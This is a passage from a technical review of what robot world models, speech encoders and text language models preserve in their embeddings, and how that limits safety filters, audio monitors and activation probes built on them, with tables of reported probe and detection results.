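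Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information unrelated to the training actions, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That makes sense for planning, where random background movement is a distraction, but it is a poor fit for a safety filter that has to detect people or falling objects. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the embedding into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, which could allow it to retain information about such hazards.

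In Pendharkar's study, inverse dynamics preserved the random patch when the recorded agent usually chose the right action for it, because the actions then worked as labels for the patch's state. A world model might similarly learn to represent red lamps from data on a human driver who stops at them, but not from data on a robot that moves at random.

### Accurate predictions are no evidence of safety

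*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a model can make accurate predictions even when its embeddings omit a hazard. In the paper's simulation, a cart on a track extending 2 metres to either side balances a pole, and the encoder records only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's movement does not depend on the cart's position, so a model can predict these embeddings exactly even though they omit that position.

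Two runs started with the pole at the same angle but with different cart positions and speeds. The embeddings were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds. A monitor that compared predicted embeddings with actual ones would have found no error in either run. Access to earlier embeddings would not have helped, because those were identical too.

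### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

A safety filter can lack information it needs even when its encoder keeps everything in the image. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap when the observations do not show whether a failure is happening now. They call it a prediction gap when a failure is visible once it happens, but the observations do not contain enough information for the world model to predict it.

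Their test of an estimation gap was the pan of wax, where the filter with only a colour camera failed in 85% of 20 trials. To measure the gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate the probability of a hazard from the embedding of an observation. From the probe's average penalty in bits, the same penalty that defines usable information, they calculated

normalised information = (H(y) − average penalty) / H(y)

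where H(y) is the entropy of the safety label y. A probe that always states the overall frequency of hazards scores 0, and one that is always certain and correct scores 1. The score is a lower bound on the normalised mutual information, because a more flexible readout might find more.

The table also includes a second task, in which a robot pours from an opaque bottle and a hazard means that rice has spilled.

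| Task and sensor | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

The colour camera's accuracy of 0.870 looks good only because most observations are safe. A probe that always stated the overall frequency of hazards would also have a high accuracy, but its normalised information would be 0. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and hazardous observations, also corrects for this imbalance. When it is rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the colour camera scores 0.25 and the infrared camera scores 0.97, which separates them at least as clearly as normalised information does.

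The colour camera's low score is probably due to the sensor, not the pretraining objective, since this world model learned to reconstruct that camera's images.

The rice task shows a prediction gap because the colour camera detects a spill almost perfectly but cannot show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model that used only this camera gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with an added touch sensor did so for only one such sequence.

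A probe on the current observation cannot reveal this gap. Kim and colleagues instead ran each world model forward for 16 steps and compared its forecasts with what happened. Even then, the average F1 scores were close, at 0.988 for the camera alone and 0.991 with touch. But where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

A safety filter can keep a robot in danger if the filter cannot observe that danger. In one simulation, a vehicle heats up on a hot surface, but colour images show the damage only after the vehicle has left. A filter trained only on colour images kept the vehicle on the surface, where no damage ever became visible. A filter that also had infrared images drove it away in time.

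### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

Infrared cameras may be too expensive to put on every robot. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images only. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 with the filter trained on colour alone.

The extra training did not give the filter a way to measure temperature, as the normalised information in its embeddings was only 0.15, no better than before. The filter seems to have learned to respond to overheating by lifting the pan, but not exactly when to do so. It intervened when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image was 0.52, although only 0.75 counts as overheating. With a real infrared camera, it intervened at 0.70, and its timing varied much less. Lifting the pan early would often mean that the wax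 or food was not yet hot enough.

### A bound on missed hazards

Without a better sensor or encoder, a builder can still limit how many hazards the filter misses by choosing a stricter threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using n hazards held out from training. The filter scores each hazard, with higher scores for more suspicious actions. To keep the chance of accepting a new hazard at or below δ, the builder rounds δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. The filter accepts only actions that score below it.

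For example, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters with 598 hazards and δ = 0.02. The threshold is the 11th lowest score, since 0.02 · 599 = 11.98, which is rounded down to 11. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution as the calibration hazards, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11, so the probability of accepting it is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

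The proof does not depend on the quality of the embedding. A filter with random scores also satisfies the bound, but only by refusing about 98% of safe actions. The bound holds only if the builder fixes the encoder and the scoring rule before looking at the calibration hazards. It can also fail if the robot later encounters different kinds of hazard, or if its planner proposes different actions from those in the calibration data.

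In the rice task, Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters to accept at most about 12% of spills. Each filter then allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, which is close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with a touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. The camera-only filter had to refuse any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the limit for the filter with a touch sensor was 24%.

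### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

To estimate how much of this caution a filter needs because of its embedding, Mootz and colleagues recorded many transitions, each consisting of a situation and an action, and labelled each one safe or hazardous by its outcome. They then grouped transitions with similar embeddings and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

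Suppose the data contain 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in three cells.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 10)/100 = 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to catch every logged hazard, so it also refuses the 40% of safe transitions in them. It can accept every other cell, so 40% is the minimum. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the lowest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse without missing a logged hazard.

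This is a practical version of the argument about fibres, since two real camera images almost never have exactly the same embedding. But the overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, however bad. The overlap can therefore compare encoders with equally fine cells, but it is not a lower bound on the error of a filter that can make different decisions within a cell.

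### Three filters in a maze

In the maze, the ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or the block. The block stayed in one place during each episode but moved between episodes. Mootz and colleagues used the safety labels in three ways: to train a classifier on the finished world model's embedding, to add a label-prediction term to the world model's training, and to train a separate encoder on the labels alone. The planner always used the original world model, and they calibrated every filter with δ = 0.02.

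| Measure | Finished world model | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Matched pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

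All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, the rate targeted in the conformal calibration, but the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions. The 2% average hid a serious weakness in the filter on the finished world model, which accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The calibration allowed this because it bounds only the average miss rate across all hazards, and most hazards did not involve the block.

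The same weakness appears in the 600 matched pairs, in which the two scenes differ only in the position of the block. With the finished world model, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, where it would have let the ball hit the block.

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder's filter reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts to 1% or less, but in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal, they stopped the ball before it reached a goal or touched anything.

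A low refusal rate also depends on how easily the classifier can use the information. When the researchers gave the same type of classifier the simulator's exact state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder. The exact state contains everything needed to decide, so the encoder's output was evidently easier for the classifier to use.

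Unlike Pendharkar's random patch, the block was perfectly predictable, because it never moved during an episode. Encoding it would not have increased the world model's prediction error. But the training combined latent prediction with Toso and colleagues' inverse dynamics, and information about the block rarely helps with either task. The block affects the ball's movement only on contact, and the encoder received the ball's position and velocity directly. The most likely explanation is that using the part of the image that showed the block would barely have lowered the encoder's training loss.

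### Why labels helped in one study and not in another

Adding labels to the training fully restored the lost cue in Pendharkar's study, but in the maze it allowed the filter to separate only 10% of the matched pairs. One probable reason is that the maze labels revealed less about the cue. Pendharkar's agent earned a reward if and only if its action matched the patch, so the action and the reward together reveal the patch. In the maze, whether an action is safe depends not only on the block but also on the ball's position and speed, the walls and the action itself, so a network can predict most of the labels correctly without recording the block.

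*Latent Safety Filters* supports this explanation. For the cart on its track, the researchers trained 30 small encoders with a term that made the cart's position readable from the embedding, and 30 without it. They estimated how much the true safety margin can fall between states with the same embedding, on a scale where the margin is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its end. The median was 0.803 without the term and 0.032 with it. The position label describes the missing cue directly, since the cart's position alone determines the safety margin. Prediction error was slightly higher on average for the encoders trained with the term, so it would have been a poor guide to which encoders were better.

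The weight of the label term may also matter. *Latent Safety Filters* gave it ten times the weight of the prediction loss, while the maze study weighted the two equally. In the maze, the labels made the distance between the two scenes of a matched pair about 900 times larger as a fraction of the typical distance between different scenes, but that fraction still reached only around 1%. A larger weight might have made the difference big enough for the classifier to use, though it might also have made the planner's predictions less accurate.

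The separate encoder's success does not settle whether labels and prediction compete, because that encoder was a convolutional network with an embedding of 20 numbers, while the world model's was a vision transformer with an embedding of 192. Mootz and colleagues also trained only one world model with labels, so chance may have affected its result. A better test would be to train the same architecture several times with different label weights, and to compare safety labels with labels for the block's position.

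All three studies are small. Pendharkar's images measure at most 32 by 32 pixels, the maze study used one environment and one world model, and the encoders for the cart received the physical state instead of images. The studies show that a world model can lose information about a hazard that a safety filter needs, but nobody has measured how often this happens in large models trained on real robots.

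## Speech models: what transcription and masked prediction keep of voice and background

Suppose a caller tells an emergency line, "I'm fine, you can cancel the ambulance." The words are harmless, but a monitor may need to raise an alarm if the caller is whispering in fear, someone else has taken the phone, a computer generated the voice, or a gun went off in the background. A transcript contains none of these cues. A pretrained speech encoder may keep some of them. Its training objective is a basis for predicting which ones, but experiments have contradicted several of the obvious predictions.

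### Predicting codes for hidden sounds

The encoders wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learned by masked speech prediction. They turn a recording into frames 20 milliseconds apart and, during training, predict a code for the type of sound in each hidden frame. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, give the loss for one hidden frame as

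loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e_c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(x, e_k)/τ) ]

Here x is the network's output for the frame, e_c is the vector for the correct code c, and the sum runs over candidate codes k. The similarity sim and the temperature τ work as in SimCLR's loss.

In HuBERT, the candidates are all the codes. The first codes come from clustering simple acoustic measurements of the frames. A network learns to predict these codes, its features are clustered to get new codes, and another network is trained from scratch on those. In wav2vec 2.0, the candidates are the correct code and the codes of other hidden frames in the same recording, and the network learns the codes during training. WavLM uses HuBERT's method but adds noise or a second voice to some recordings and trains the network to predict the codes of the original speech.

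Because HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 use different sets of candidates, wav2vec 2.0 should keep less information about who is speaking. Suppose the vowel in "fine" has one code for high voices and another for low ones. A HuBERT network that encodes the vowel but not the voice cannot distinguish between the two codes, so its loss is at least log 2 = 0.69. Encoding the voice reduces that loss. In wav2vec 2.0, all the candidates come from the same caller, so the other version of the vowel is rarely among them and encoding the voice reduces the loss only slightly.

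Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT on the same 960 hours of audiobooks with each set of candidates, and found that the choice of candidates mattered much less than the number of training rounds. After one round, the features correlated most strongly with speaker identity in the last layers. After two rounds, that correlation dropped sharply in those layers, and after three it was lower still, while the correlation with words rose. A wav2vec 2.0 network trained for as long as two HuBERT rounds combined behaved like HuBERT after one round.

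Their explanation is that each round clusters features that already emphasise speech sounds, so the next set of codes depends even less on the voice. They trained only small encoders, with one network per condition. But the result suggests that someone choosing a speech encoder should check where its training targets came from before studying its loss function.

### What a transcript rewards

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, learned from 680,000 hours of internet recordings with transcripts. Its encoder f turns a recording x into features, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. The loss is

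loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, f(x))

where yₜ is the token at position t. The emergency call has the same transcript whether the caller is calm or sobbing, so it seems natural to expect the encoder to drop the sobs. However, the loss doesn't penalise an encoder for recording them.

Information about the background can even help with the words. If n is the background sound, the probability of a word w given the recording is

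P(w | x) = Σₙ P(n | x) P(w | x, n)

A speech recogniser can cope with background noise in two ways. It can remove the noise from its features, which makes them noise-invariant, or it can represent the noise and use it to interpret the speech, which is called noise-conditioned recognition. For example, a hiss after "ambulance" could be the end of "ambulances" or a running tap, and a network that recognises the tap can discount the hiss. Both methods can achieve a low loss.

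Early evidence suggested that training a model to transcribe speech removes information about voice and background. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, trained small recognisers on 100 hours of audiobooks, then trained other networks to rebuild the speech from each layer. They tested the rebuilt speech with a system that decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, so guessing gives 50%. The EER was about 3% on the original recordings, 4% on speech rebuilt from the first layer of one recogniser and 48% on speech rebuilt from the last. When they added piano music to the input, a recogniser trained on noisy speech had mostly removed it by its first recurrent layer.

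The rebuilding networks received only one frame at a time, so they may have missed information spread over several frames. Even so, an EER near 50% made it reasonable to think that recognisers discard the voice.

### Whisper keeps the background

In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for background sounds in Whisper. They used ESC-50, which has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes such as sirens and chainsaws. They froze each encoder, trained a readout to name the class, and tested it on held-out recordings. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would give 2%. The linear readout uses a weighted average of all the layers, and the transformer readout can also use the order of events.

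| Frozen encoder | Linear readout | Transformer readout |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| wav2vec2-Large-Robust | 78.5 | 82.8 |

Whisper's last layer alone gave 87.0% accuracy. In the other speech models that Gong and colleagues tested, deeper layers contained less information about the sounds, but Whisper's layers remained informative to the end. Yet Whisper was also the best at transcribing speech mixed with ESC-50 sounds. *Beyond Transcription*, a 2025 study, found a similar pattern in Whisper's encoder, where accuracy at separating clean from noisy recordings was 58.4% at the start and 90.0% at layer 27.

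To see whether Whisper uses this information, Gong and colleagues measured, for each of the 50 sound classes, how well a linear readout could recognise the sound and how much worse Whisper's transcripts became when the sound drowned out the speech. Whisper transcribed speech poorly over most of the sounds that the readout could not recognise. It transcribed speech well over many of the recognisable sounds but not all of them, since some overlap too heavily with speech. This pattern is expected of noise-conditioned recognition, but a correlation across classes doesn't prove that Whisper relies on the information.

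Whisper is the clearest example of why invariance can't be inferred from the training objective. Its developers trained it on transcripts without labels for background sounds, but its features still carry information about those sounds. Gong and colleagues think Whisper differs from other recognisers mainly because its training data are much larger and more varied. The architecture may also contribute, since Li and colleagues' recognisers produce text directly from the last layer, whereas Whisper has a separate decoder that can still use information about the noise. Gong and colleagues also stress that noise-invariant features remain a practical choice when training data are limited.

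The experiment is only partial evidence that Whisper's features would reveal the gunshot. ESC-50 has no gunshot class, and Gong and colleagues trained their readouts on sounds without speech over them. Averaging over time also weakens the signal from a short sound, just as averaging patches weakens the signal from a small object. On a larger collection with 527 kinds of sound, replacing the linear readout with a transformer that reads the frames in order raised mean average precision from 25.7 to 32.1.

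In *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about voice and background sound a transcript lacks. Their system gives a language model both Whisper's transcript and its encoder features. The system identified 7.7% of ESC-50 sounds with only the transcript and 81.9% with only the features. Its accuracy at identifying the speaker's emotion was 45.4% with the transcript, 58.6% with the features and 65.2% with both. The researchers trained the system on both inputs and removed one only during testing, so a system designed for a single input might do better.

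### Tone of voice

Results for emotion recognition range from little better than guessing to above 90%, largely because the tests differ. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) trained nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks on each layer of several speech models, for ten tasks other than transcribing words. Emotion and word stress were among the hardest. The table gives the neural networks' F1 scores, averaged over classes, for one encoder.

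| Task | Earliest features | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background sound | 69.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Speaker's distance from the microphone | 90.1 | 84.2 | 63.3 |
| Accent | 86.3 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| Word stress | 25.8 | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Emotion | 18.8 | 20.1 | 21.6 |

Guessing at random among the seven emotions scores about 11. The recordings come from a television comedy and contain knocking, car horns and other noise, so a low score could reflect difficult recordings as much as missing information.

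By contrast, *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports emotion accuracies of 92% to 96% on validation data for eleven encoders trained by masked prediction. But only 16% of the data comes from emotional speech datasets, and the rest is labelled "neutral". A classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 84%, and one that recognised which dataset a recording came from could do better.

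Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, avoid both problems by using recordings of the same speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They tested each linear probe on a speaker it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from about 51% at the start of Whisper's encoder to 83% at the last layer, compared with 14% for guessing. The words could not reveal the style, so the encoder had kept the tone of voice despite being trained only on transcripts, and the tone was easier to read in later layers.

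Koduru and colleagues also report that Whisper's embeddings have almost the same geometry in every style. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among sentences in one style with those in another, and found scores between 0.92 and 1.00, where 1 means that the patterns match exactly. CKA first subtracts each style's average embedding. If laughing shifted every sentence's embedding by the same vector, CKA would still be 1, but a linear probe could easily detect the shift. The high scores are therefore consistent with the probe's results, and do not show that the embeddings are nearly identical.

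Noise affects which encoder is best, so a monitor for a noisy phone line may need a different encoder from one for studio recordings. Shi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of ASR Representations in Real-world Noisy Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that Whisper's features were better for recognizing emotion in noisy speech than fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Whisper's features also beat classifiers that read a correct transcript, but became less reliable when other people were talking in the background. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that Whisper did worse at emotion recognition than HuBERT and WavLM models of similar size.

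Asking a language model about the tone of a call is less reliable than using a probe. Koduru and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio, which combines a Whisper-derived encoder with a language model, to describe how each recording sounded. The model was right 19.7% of the time and recognised only 1.2% of the whispered recordings, although probes throughout its language model identified the style with 78–80% accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also learned to generate speech, was right 53.7% of the time and recognised 93.9% of the whispers. Koduru and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on speech generation, which rewards the model for continuing to use tone, but the two models also connect their encoders to the language model differently.

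### Speaker identity and pitch

Different properties of a voice are easiest to read at different layers. The table shows which layer Chiu and colleagues found best for each property in three 24-layer encoders.

| Encoder | Speaker | Pitch | Speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 19 | 1 | 15 |
| HuBERT Large | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| WavLM Large | 3 | 3 | 20 |

A monitor that reads only one layer could therefore detect unusually fast speech but miss a change of speaker, or the reverse. The late peak for speaker identity in wav2vec 2.0 is consistent with Huo and Dunbar's finding that repeated rounds of training push speaker information out of the last layers. This support is weak because the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model peaked at layer 3.

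Probes can usually still identify speakers from a model's last layers, though less accurately than from earlier ones. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) trained probes to identify speakers in two collections of Mandarin speech. In one collection, accuracy with WavLM fell from about 97% in its first layers to 76% in its last four. In the other, easier collection, accuracy with a small Whisper model fell from a peak of 97.5% to 92.0% at layer 6. Both losses are much smaller than the near-complete loss in Li and colleagues' small recognisers.

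Training a pretrained encoder to transcribe speech weakens the information it keeps about the speaker. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) compared versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 before and after such training. After it, the distances between voices in the deeper layers agreed less well with human judgements of voice similarity. Developers publish both versions under almost the same name, so a builder who needs speaker identity should check which version the monitor uses.

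Some recent models have no separate speech encoder. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examined Gemma-4-12B, whose language-model layers process the audio from the start. Speaker identity became much harder to read in the deeper layers, but pitch and gender remained accessible. A monitor that reads a deep layer might therefore detect a change of speaker from a man to a woman but miss a change from one woman to another.

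### Discrete speech tokens

Some systems convert speech into a sequence of codes, or tokens, so that a language model can process it like text. The usual method is to cluster an encoder's features and replace each feature vector z with the centre of the nearest cluster, Q(z). The difference is the residue:

r = z − Q(z)

A monitor that receives only the tokens cannot use the residue. If fear shifts an embedding but leaves it in the same cluster, the token stays the same and the cue is lost. With 1,024 codes, each token contains at most 10 bits, so at 25 tokens per second the monitor receives at most 250 bits per second about everything in the recording.

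In *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025) turned this loss into a method for handling noise. They froze Whisper and trained a module between its encoder and decoder that compresses the features into tokens. One part of the training objective pulls the tokens for noisy speech towards the features of the same speech without noise. Another part trains a small classifier to identify the type of noise from what the tokens leave out, which encourages the module to put information about the noise there. The classifier was right for 98.23% of recordings with new speakers but familiar kinds of noise.

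On noisy test recordings, the word error rate fell from 13.72% with unmodified Whisper to 2.47%. Most of this improvement probably came from training on similar recordings rather than from removing noise, because unmodified Whisper had an error rate of 12.79% even on the clean versions, and a trained module without tokens reached 3.78%. In a simpler version of the system, adding the noise classifier to training reduced the error rate from 3.89% to 3.63%.

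A gunshot monitor would naturally use the residue, but only because Gopal and colleagues trained the residue to record noise. Ordinary clustering leaves a residue that can contain any mixture of noise, voice and tone, and many systems discard it once they have the tokens.

A speaker can still be recognisable from which tokens occur often. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* counted the tokens in each recording and ignored their order. The counts revealed more about the speaker with HuBERT's clusters than with EnCodec, a system that compresses audio for playback. This is surprising because EnCodec's tokens have to preserve enough of the voice to rebuild it, though a readout that used their order might well find more about the speaker. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) found that building the clusters from emotional speech made the tokens more sensitive to rhythm and intonation,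 even with the same encoder.

### Detecting a synthetic voice

A synthetic voice can say the right words in a convincing tone, so a detector must rely on subtler traces of how a computer produced the sound. Hurt and O'Donnell tested which frozen encoders keep such traces in *Is Broader Better?* (2026). They trained the same kind of readout on each encoder, using the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of benchmarks for synthetic speech. They then tested the readouts on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, and on the newer and larger ASVspoof 5.

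The table gives the EER in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the official ASVspoof 5 cost, which weights accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine voice. A detector that ignored the recording would score 1 on this measure.

| Encoder | Pretraining languages | In-the-Wild EER | ASVspoof 5 EER | ASVspoof 5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 0.94 |
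| HuBERT | 1 | 26.5 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| XLSR-53 | 53 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 0.65 |
| XLS-R | 128 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 0.56 |
| MMS | 1,406 | 22.7 | 24.4 | 0.65 |

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are the same size and learned from the same English audiobooks, and Hurt and O'Donnell credit HuBERT's advantage on In-the-Wild to its objective. But the two encoders differ in their targets and training rounds as well as their candidates, and Huo and Dunbar found that the rounds explained the differences they measured. Nobody has repeated Huo and Dunbar's controlled comparison for synthetic voices. HuBERT's advantage also has little practical value on ASVspoof 5, where both encoders did about as badly as a detector that ignores the recording.

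The last three encoders share wav2vec 2.0's objective but all did much better than it on ASVspoof 5, so the pretraining data seem to matter more there than the choice between these objectives. More languages also meant more hours of speech, and the table can't separate their effects. Adding languages beyond XLS-R's 128 brought no gain. The figures are unstable, since XLS-R's EER on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 15.0% to 32.9% over the three runs.

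Small changes in how the readout receives the features can reverse the ranking of two encoders. *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASVspoof 5 EER of 16.7% for XEUS, a larger multilingual encoder, and 39.6% for XLSR-53. In *Is Broader Better?*, XEUS had 34.0% and XLSR-53 had 25.4%. That study rescaled all the features to the same size because XLSR-53's raw features were about 150 times as large as those of MMS. Without rescaling, the readout learns at a very different speed for each encoder, so XLSR-53's 39.6% may reflect how the readout was trained more than what the encoder lost.

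The choice of layer also matters. Hurt and O'Donnell averaged the last four layers, but *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an In-the-Wild EER of 5.6% for XLS-R's layer 6 alone, against 9.8% for a readout that pooled all layers. In these results, traces of synthesis were easiest to detect in the lower half of the network, before the features became more specialised for the pretraining task.

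Some layers may seem good at detecting fake speech because they register silence. In the 2019 ASVspoof data, genuine recordings have more silence at the start and end than fake ones. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a classifier on each of the 12 layers of a small WavLM encoder. When they trimmed the silence from the test recordings only, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. When they trimmed the training recordings too, layer 5 remained the best, but layers 1 and 2 fell to near the bottom of the ranking. About 14 of the 66 pairs of layers changed order.

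The best layer also changes with the test data. Elabid and Arar found layer 4 best on In-the-Wild, but they cite a study of the same encoder on ASVspoof 5 in which layer 11 was best. They found that adding zeros to the end of a recording, a common way to make all inputs equally long, changes WavLM's features for the speech itself. This happens because an early stage of the encoder normalises its values over the whole input, including the zeros. At layer 4, the features of padded and unpadded recordings differed by 31% on average, enough to make a monitor's score depend on the length of the call.

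## Text models: what next-word prediction offers to probes and embedding-based filters

A company that runs a chat assistant may want to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. It could use a probe on the assistant's activations, which come from a model that learned mainly by predicting the next token. It could also use an embedding-based filter, which turns each message into a single embedding and blocks messages whose embeddings are close to those of known attacks. The filter's encoder usually learned to place texts with similar meanings close together. Both objectives train a model to recognise what a message is about, but neither directly trains it to recognise that the sender wants to do harm.

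### What next-token prediction rewards

For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Text that follows a request for malware is more likely to contain program code, security terms and warnings. A network can predict those tokens better if its activations encode that the request is for malware, so training favours activations that do. Training does not favour encoding a property that has no effect on the later text.

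In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) treat text as the output of a process whose hidden states a reader cannot observe. They work out that an ideal predictor has to keep track of its belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

Suppose that every document comes from one of two kinds of source. A careful source makes true statements 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. If p is the probability that the source is careful, a true statement changes it to

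p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.5(1 − p))

and a false statement changes it to 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.5(1 − p)). Starting from 0.5, the belief rises to 0.64 after a true statement and falls to 0.17 after a false one. After one of each it is 0.26, whichever came first. The two orders lead to the same predictions for all later text, so the loss gives a network no reason to keep them apart. The network may still do so, since language models almost surely give different prompts different states, but the difference could be too small for a monitor to use.

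Two histories can also lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues give the example of a sequence that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After 1, 0, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is a 1 three times out of four. A network that treated these two histories as the same would predict the next bit equally well but the following one worse.

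A recurrent network carries everything forward in one state, so it has to keep such differences to predict as well as possible. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens. To test it, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the regression worked well on the last layer alone. Another process produced two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, and many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. For this process, the regression failed on any one layer alone but worked on all the layers combined. A monitor that read only the last layer would therefore have missed distinctions that were present in the combined layers.

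These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A process that produces ordinary language would need far more states than a network has dimensions, so a language model must compress its belief states. Shai and colleagues leave open which distinctions this compression loses.

### How a truth direction can arise

Probes on language models can often separate true statements from false ones along a single direction, even though the loss rewards predicting the text whether or not it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects one falsehood can predict that more will follow.

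They calculated how much this helps in a simple case. Each training example names a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital, followed by a second subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random choices from N possibilities. Consider a model that has memorised the correct attributes and is about to predict the second one. For large N, its average loss is

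without knowing whether the first was true: −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/N)

knowing whether the first was true: (1 − ρ) log N

The terms with N cancel when we subtract, which leaves −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), the entropy of the truth label. Recognising truth therefore saves one bit when half the examples are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are true, and no bits when all are true.

The experiments mostly follow this calculation. With ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear truth signal appeared after about 7,500 batches, and around the same time the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false statement. The signal still emerged at ρ = 0.999, though later. It did not emerge at ρ = 1, which contradicts the researchers' simpler model with fixed attention. When they let that model learn where to attend, it soon ignored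 the earlier statement, which carried no useful information.

The reward also disappears if falsehoods occur independently of each other, because knowing that one statement is false then doesn't help predict whether the next one is. Training only on reference works with a few scattered misprints would therefore do little to produce a truth direction in this way. A model trained on more varied text might still apply a direction learned elsewhere to such works, but the theory does not guarantee it.

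There is little good evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Pairs of false events from the same article were about twice as common as they would be if the labels were independent (0.090% of pairs against 0.044%). But a "false" event here is one that the article presents as not having happened, as in "the bank did not collapse", so a correct report can contain many of them.

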